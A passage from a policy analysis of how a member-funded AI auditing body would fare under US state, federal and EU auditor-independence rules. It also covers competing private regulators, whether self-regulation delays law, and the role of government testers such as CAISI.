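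The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not base whether or how much it pays on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

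A member-funded body could probably qualify in Illinois, because the Act expressly allows developers to pay their auditor. But several details of the body's design could cause trouble:

- If the body invested its reserve in a fund that held Alphabet shares, it would have a financial interest in Google.
- If members could reclaim the reserve when the body closed, they would have a financial interest in the body.
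- If a member had to pay extra for a second audit after failing the first, the amount it paid would depend on the result. The common levy should therefore cover repeat audits.

The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. With a 30 percent chance of detection, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine makes a violation unprofitable on average only if it is worth less than $300,000 to the developer. The Act matters more for making the audit a legal requirement than for its fines.

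The Act's protection for employees also leaves out reports to outside auditors. It covers staff who work on serious safety risks when they report dangers to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Someone who confides in a member-funded auditor would still depend largely on the promises in the membership contract.

California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that a state agency designates as having shown expertise in AI risk. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop criteria for choosing them. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must be free of the company's control and have no "operational or management dependence" on it.

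A body whose members run its board would fail that test, and one that relied heavily on secondees might fail too. The levy could also be awkward because A pays $50 million a year in the earlier example, while Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. The body could explain that the levy also pays for standards, testing and an incident desk, but it should price the audit separately.

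No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill offered developers much more protection, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

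The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. From 2029 they must register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) again lets the company choose its auditor and allows reasonable fees. It bars auditors from having interests that would impair their objectivity and from judging systems they built for the client. Individual auditors may not discuss working for the client during an audit, or audit work they were materially responsible for as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

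A member-funded body with independent directors could probably register. The 12-month rule would keep a developer's recent engineers away from their own work there, but it doesn't cover engineers from a competitor, so the body would still need its own rules for them.

At the federal level, six House members from both parties have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create two kinds of review. One is a yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, required for developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid financial interests between the developer and this auditor, much as Illinois does.

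Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which most existing schemes do not do. A Commerce Department official could license an IVO only after finding that the applicant had shown "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

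This is the hardest test for a member-funded body. The other American laws mainly concern the auditor's ties to the company under audit, but this one covers ties to the whole industry. A body that gets all its income from developers could argue that its fixed levy and independent directors protect it, but the official could reasonably refuse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

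The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused to.

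Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they find no qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer appoints the evaluators and may pay them. But under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management.

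A firm with hundreds of clients depends little on an ordinary fee from any one of them. But under the earlier formula, A supplies about 42 percent of the body's income, so the body might look more dependent on A than a commercial assessor would. The body's best answer is that it could use its reserve and the exit payment to survive A's departure.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses and pays | Test of independence | Would a member-funded body qualify? |
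|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed; audits start in 2028 | The developer | No financial interest either way; pay doesn't depend on the result | Probably |
| **California SB 813** | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an IVO | No operational or management dependence; market rates | Possibly, if members don't control it |
| **California AB 1405** | Signed; registration starts in 2029 | The audited company | No interest that would impair objectivity | Probably |
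| **FRONTIER Act, yearly audit** | Bill in committee | The developer | No financial interest either way | Probably |
| **FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO** | Bill in committee | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Independence from the AI industry | Doubtful |
| **EU code of practice** | In use; the Commission can impose fines | The developer chooses and may pay | No financial, operational or management dependence | Uncertain |

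All of these arrangements let the developer choose its auditor, so a member could use the joint body for its reputation and hire a more lenient firm for the audit the law requires. Each member's contract should commit it to use the body for both audits, or at least to publish the two reports side by side. Antitrust lawyers should check the first option, since it takes business from other auditors.

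Illinois lets a developer meet its state obligations by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is equivalent and also requires independent audits. A private standard alone wouldn't count, but if a federal agency adopted the body's requirements as guidance, one audit might satisfy both levels of government.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark make a broader case for letting companies choose their overseer. They argue that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that rules companies write for themselves lack democratic legitimacy.

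Under this scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show how they will achieve this outcome, and every company has to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators write and enforce the detailed rules. They compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the required outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to reach it.

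The FRONTIER Act would apply much of this to the largest AI developers. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, praises the bill because it sets one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter, likes that the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and otherwise intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

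Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, but Hadfield and Clark answer that such a regulator would lose its licence. This works well where failures are frequent, because the government has enough cases to compare regulators. It can look at thousands of car accidents, for example, and soon notice that one regulator's clients crash more often.

Judging private regulators by their clients' records works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps a developer's yearly chance of causing one at 0.1 percent, and a lenient regulator lets it rise to 1 percent. After ten years, there is a 90 percent chance that the lenient regulator's client has caused no catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for the strict regulator's client. The government would learn almost nothing from these records, so it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise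 the scheme was meant to buy from the private sector.

The FRONTIER Act seems designed to address this problem, because an IVO could also lose its licence for using obsolete methods or departing from the plan it submitted. But the market would be tiny, because few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years. An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

A legal shield would make leniency even more attractive. Under the early version of SB 813, any valid certificate would have given a developer protection in court, so developers would have had a reason to look for the easiest one. Supporters could fairly reply that developers need some reward for volunteering, but a reward this large calls for much closer supervision of the certifiers than a label that customers can ignore.

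A single member-funded body prevents this shopping around, since all its members face the same auditor. But without a competitor, it has less reason to improve its tests, and it is hard to tell whether it has become slow or expensive. A government could limit shopping around and keep some competition by licensing several auditors and assigning them to developers itself. The auditors would compete on quality for the licence and for more assignments, and developers couldn't reward the lenient ones. The results from Gujarat support this arrangement over free choice. A member-funded body could be one of the licensed auditors.

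### Preparing for regulation or displacing it

Hassabis sees a voluntary body as a step toward compulsory tests. On this view, self-regulation gives legislators tested rules and trained auditors that they would otherwise have to create from scratch.

Bernie Sanders and former OpenAI safety leader David Robinson insist on binding law instead. They have reason to worry that the planned body is already delaying government action, since the White House reportedly wants SAFA's founders to agree on standards before it does anything more.

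Recent laws partly support Hassabis's side. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since made them compulsory for the largest developers. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' laws as the foundation of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing, and developers still write their own frameworks. Voluntary practice helped bring about these laws but probably made them less demanding.

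Experiments by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz support the worry that private regulation displaces public regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An AI body should want every developer to join, but the more that do, the more it may weaken demand for a law.

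Displacement isn't always harmful. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argue that everyone can gain if companies clean up early enough to avoid a costly political fight. They also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which gave companies more reason to expect regulation. This fits Andrew King's view that voluntary programmes need outside pressure. If the body's existence leads legislators to stop threatening to act, its members lose one of their main reasons to obey it.

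The two sides disagree mostly about politics. A well-run auditor would almost certainly give a future regulator useful methods and staff, whether or not it also delayed the law. Founders can reduce the delay by writing a charter that requires the independent directors to report publicly on a fixed date, perhaps four years after launch, on which requirements should become law and whether a public inspectorate should take over. Each year the body could also give legislators a list of the rules that members broke and the developers that refused to join. Members could still lobby against a law, but they would find it harder to claim that the body had made one unnecessary.

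### Leaving the most sensitive tests to government

Two public bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, already test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither body regularly audits how developers vet their staff or review alerts, so a member-funded auditor wouldn't have to duplicate their work.

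Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests for the gravest risks, and one of the strongest reasons is secrecy. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has therefore tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. A private body could seek security clearances, but thieves would then have one more place to steal dangerous questions and answers from. A joint body would also have members whose staff and investors come from many countries.

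Public testers don't depend on the developers' levy, and their findings can quickly reach police, intelligence agencies and public health officials. But a government may have its own reasons to be lenient. A state that wants to use a model for hacking, for example, might prefer not to disclose how good the model is at it. Public testers also depend on political support, as the PCAOB does, and on developers' cooperation. Britain's institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

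Some legislators want to end the dependence on cooperation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before release. An earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had separate sections on CAISI and on independent verification, so a bill can provide for both.

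Suppose A gives its final model to CAISI for tests on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. CAISI could tell the member-funded auditor which version it tested, when, and whether the model exceeded the agreed limit, without revealing the test questions. The auditor would then check that A released the same version and applied the safeguards required for that result. If CAISI didn't get enough time or access, the auditor would report the requirement as "not verified". The auditor should also keep enough in-house testing skill, or a contract with an outside evaluator, to cover the less secret fields if the government withdraws.

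Incident reports need a similar link. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting to the body's own incident desk must not delay this. When the body learns of such an incident, it should ask the member for proof that the authority knows, and notify the authority itself if the member can't provide any. INPO has a similar duty towards the NRC. The membership contract needs to permit the body to notify authorities, because a member may otherwise claim a breach of confidentiality.
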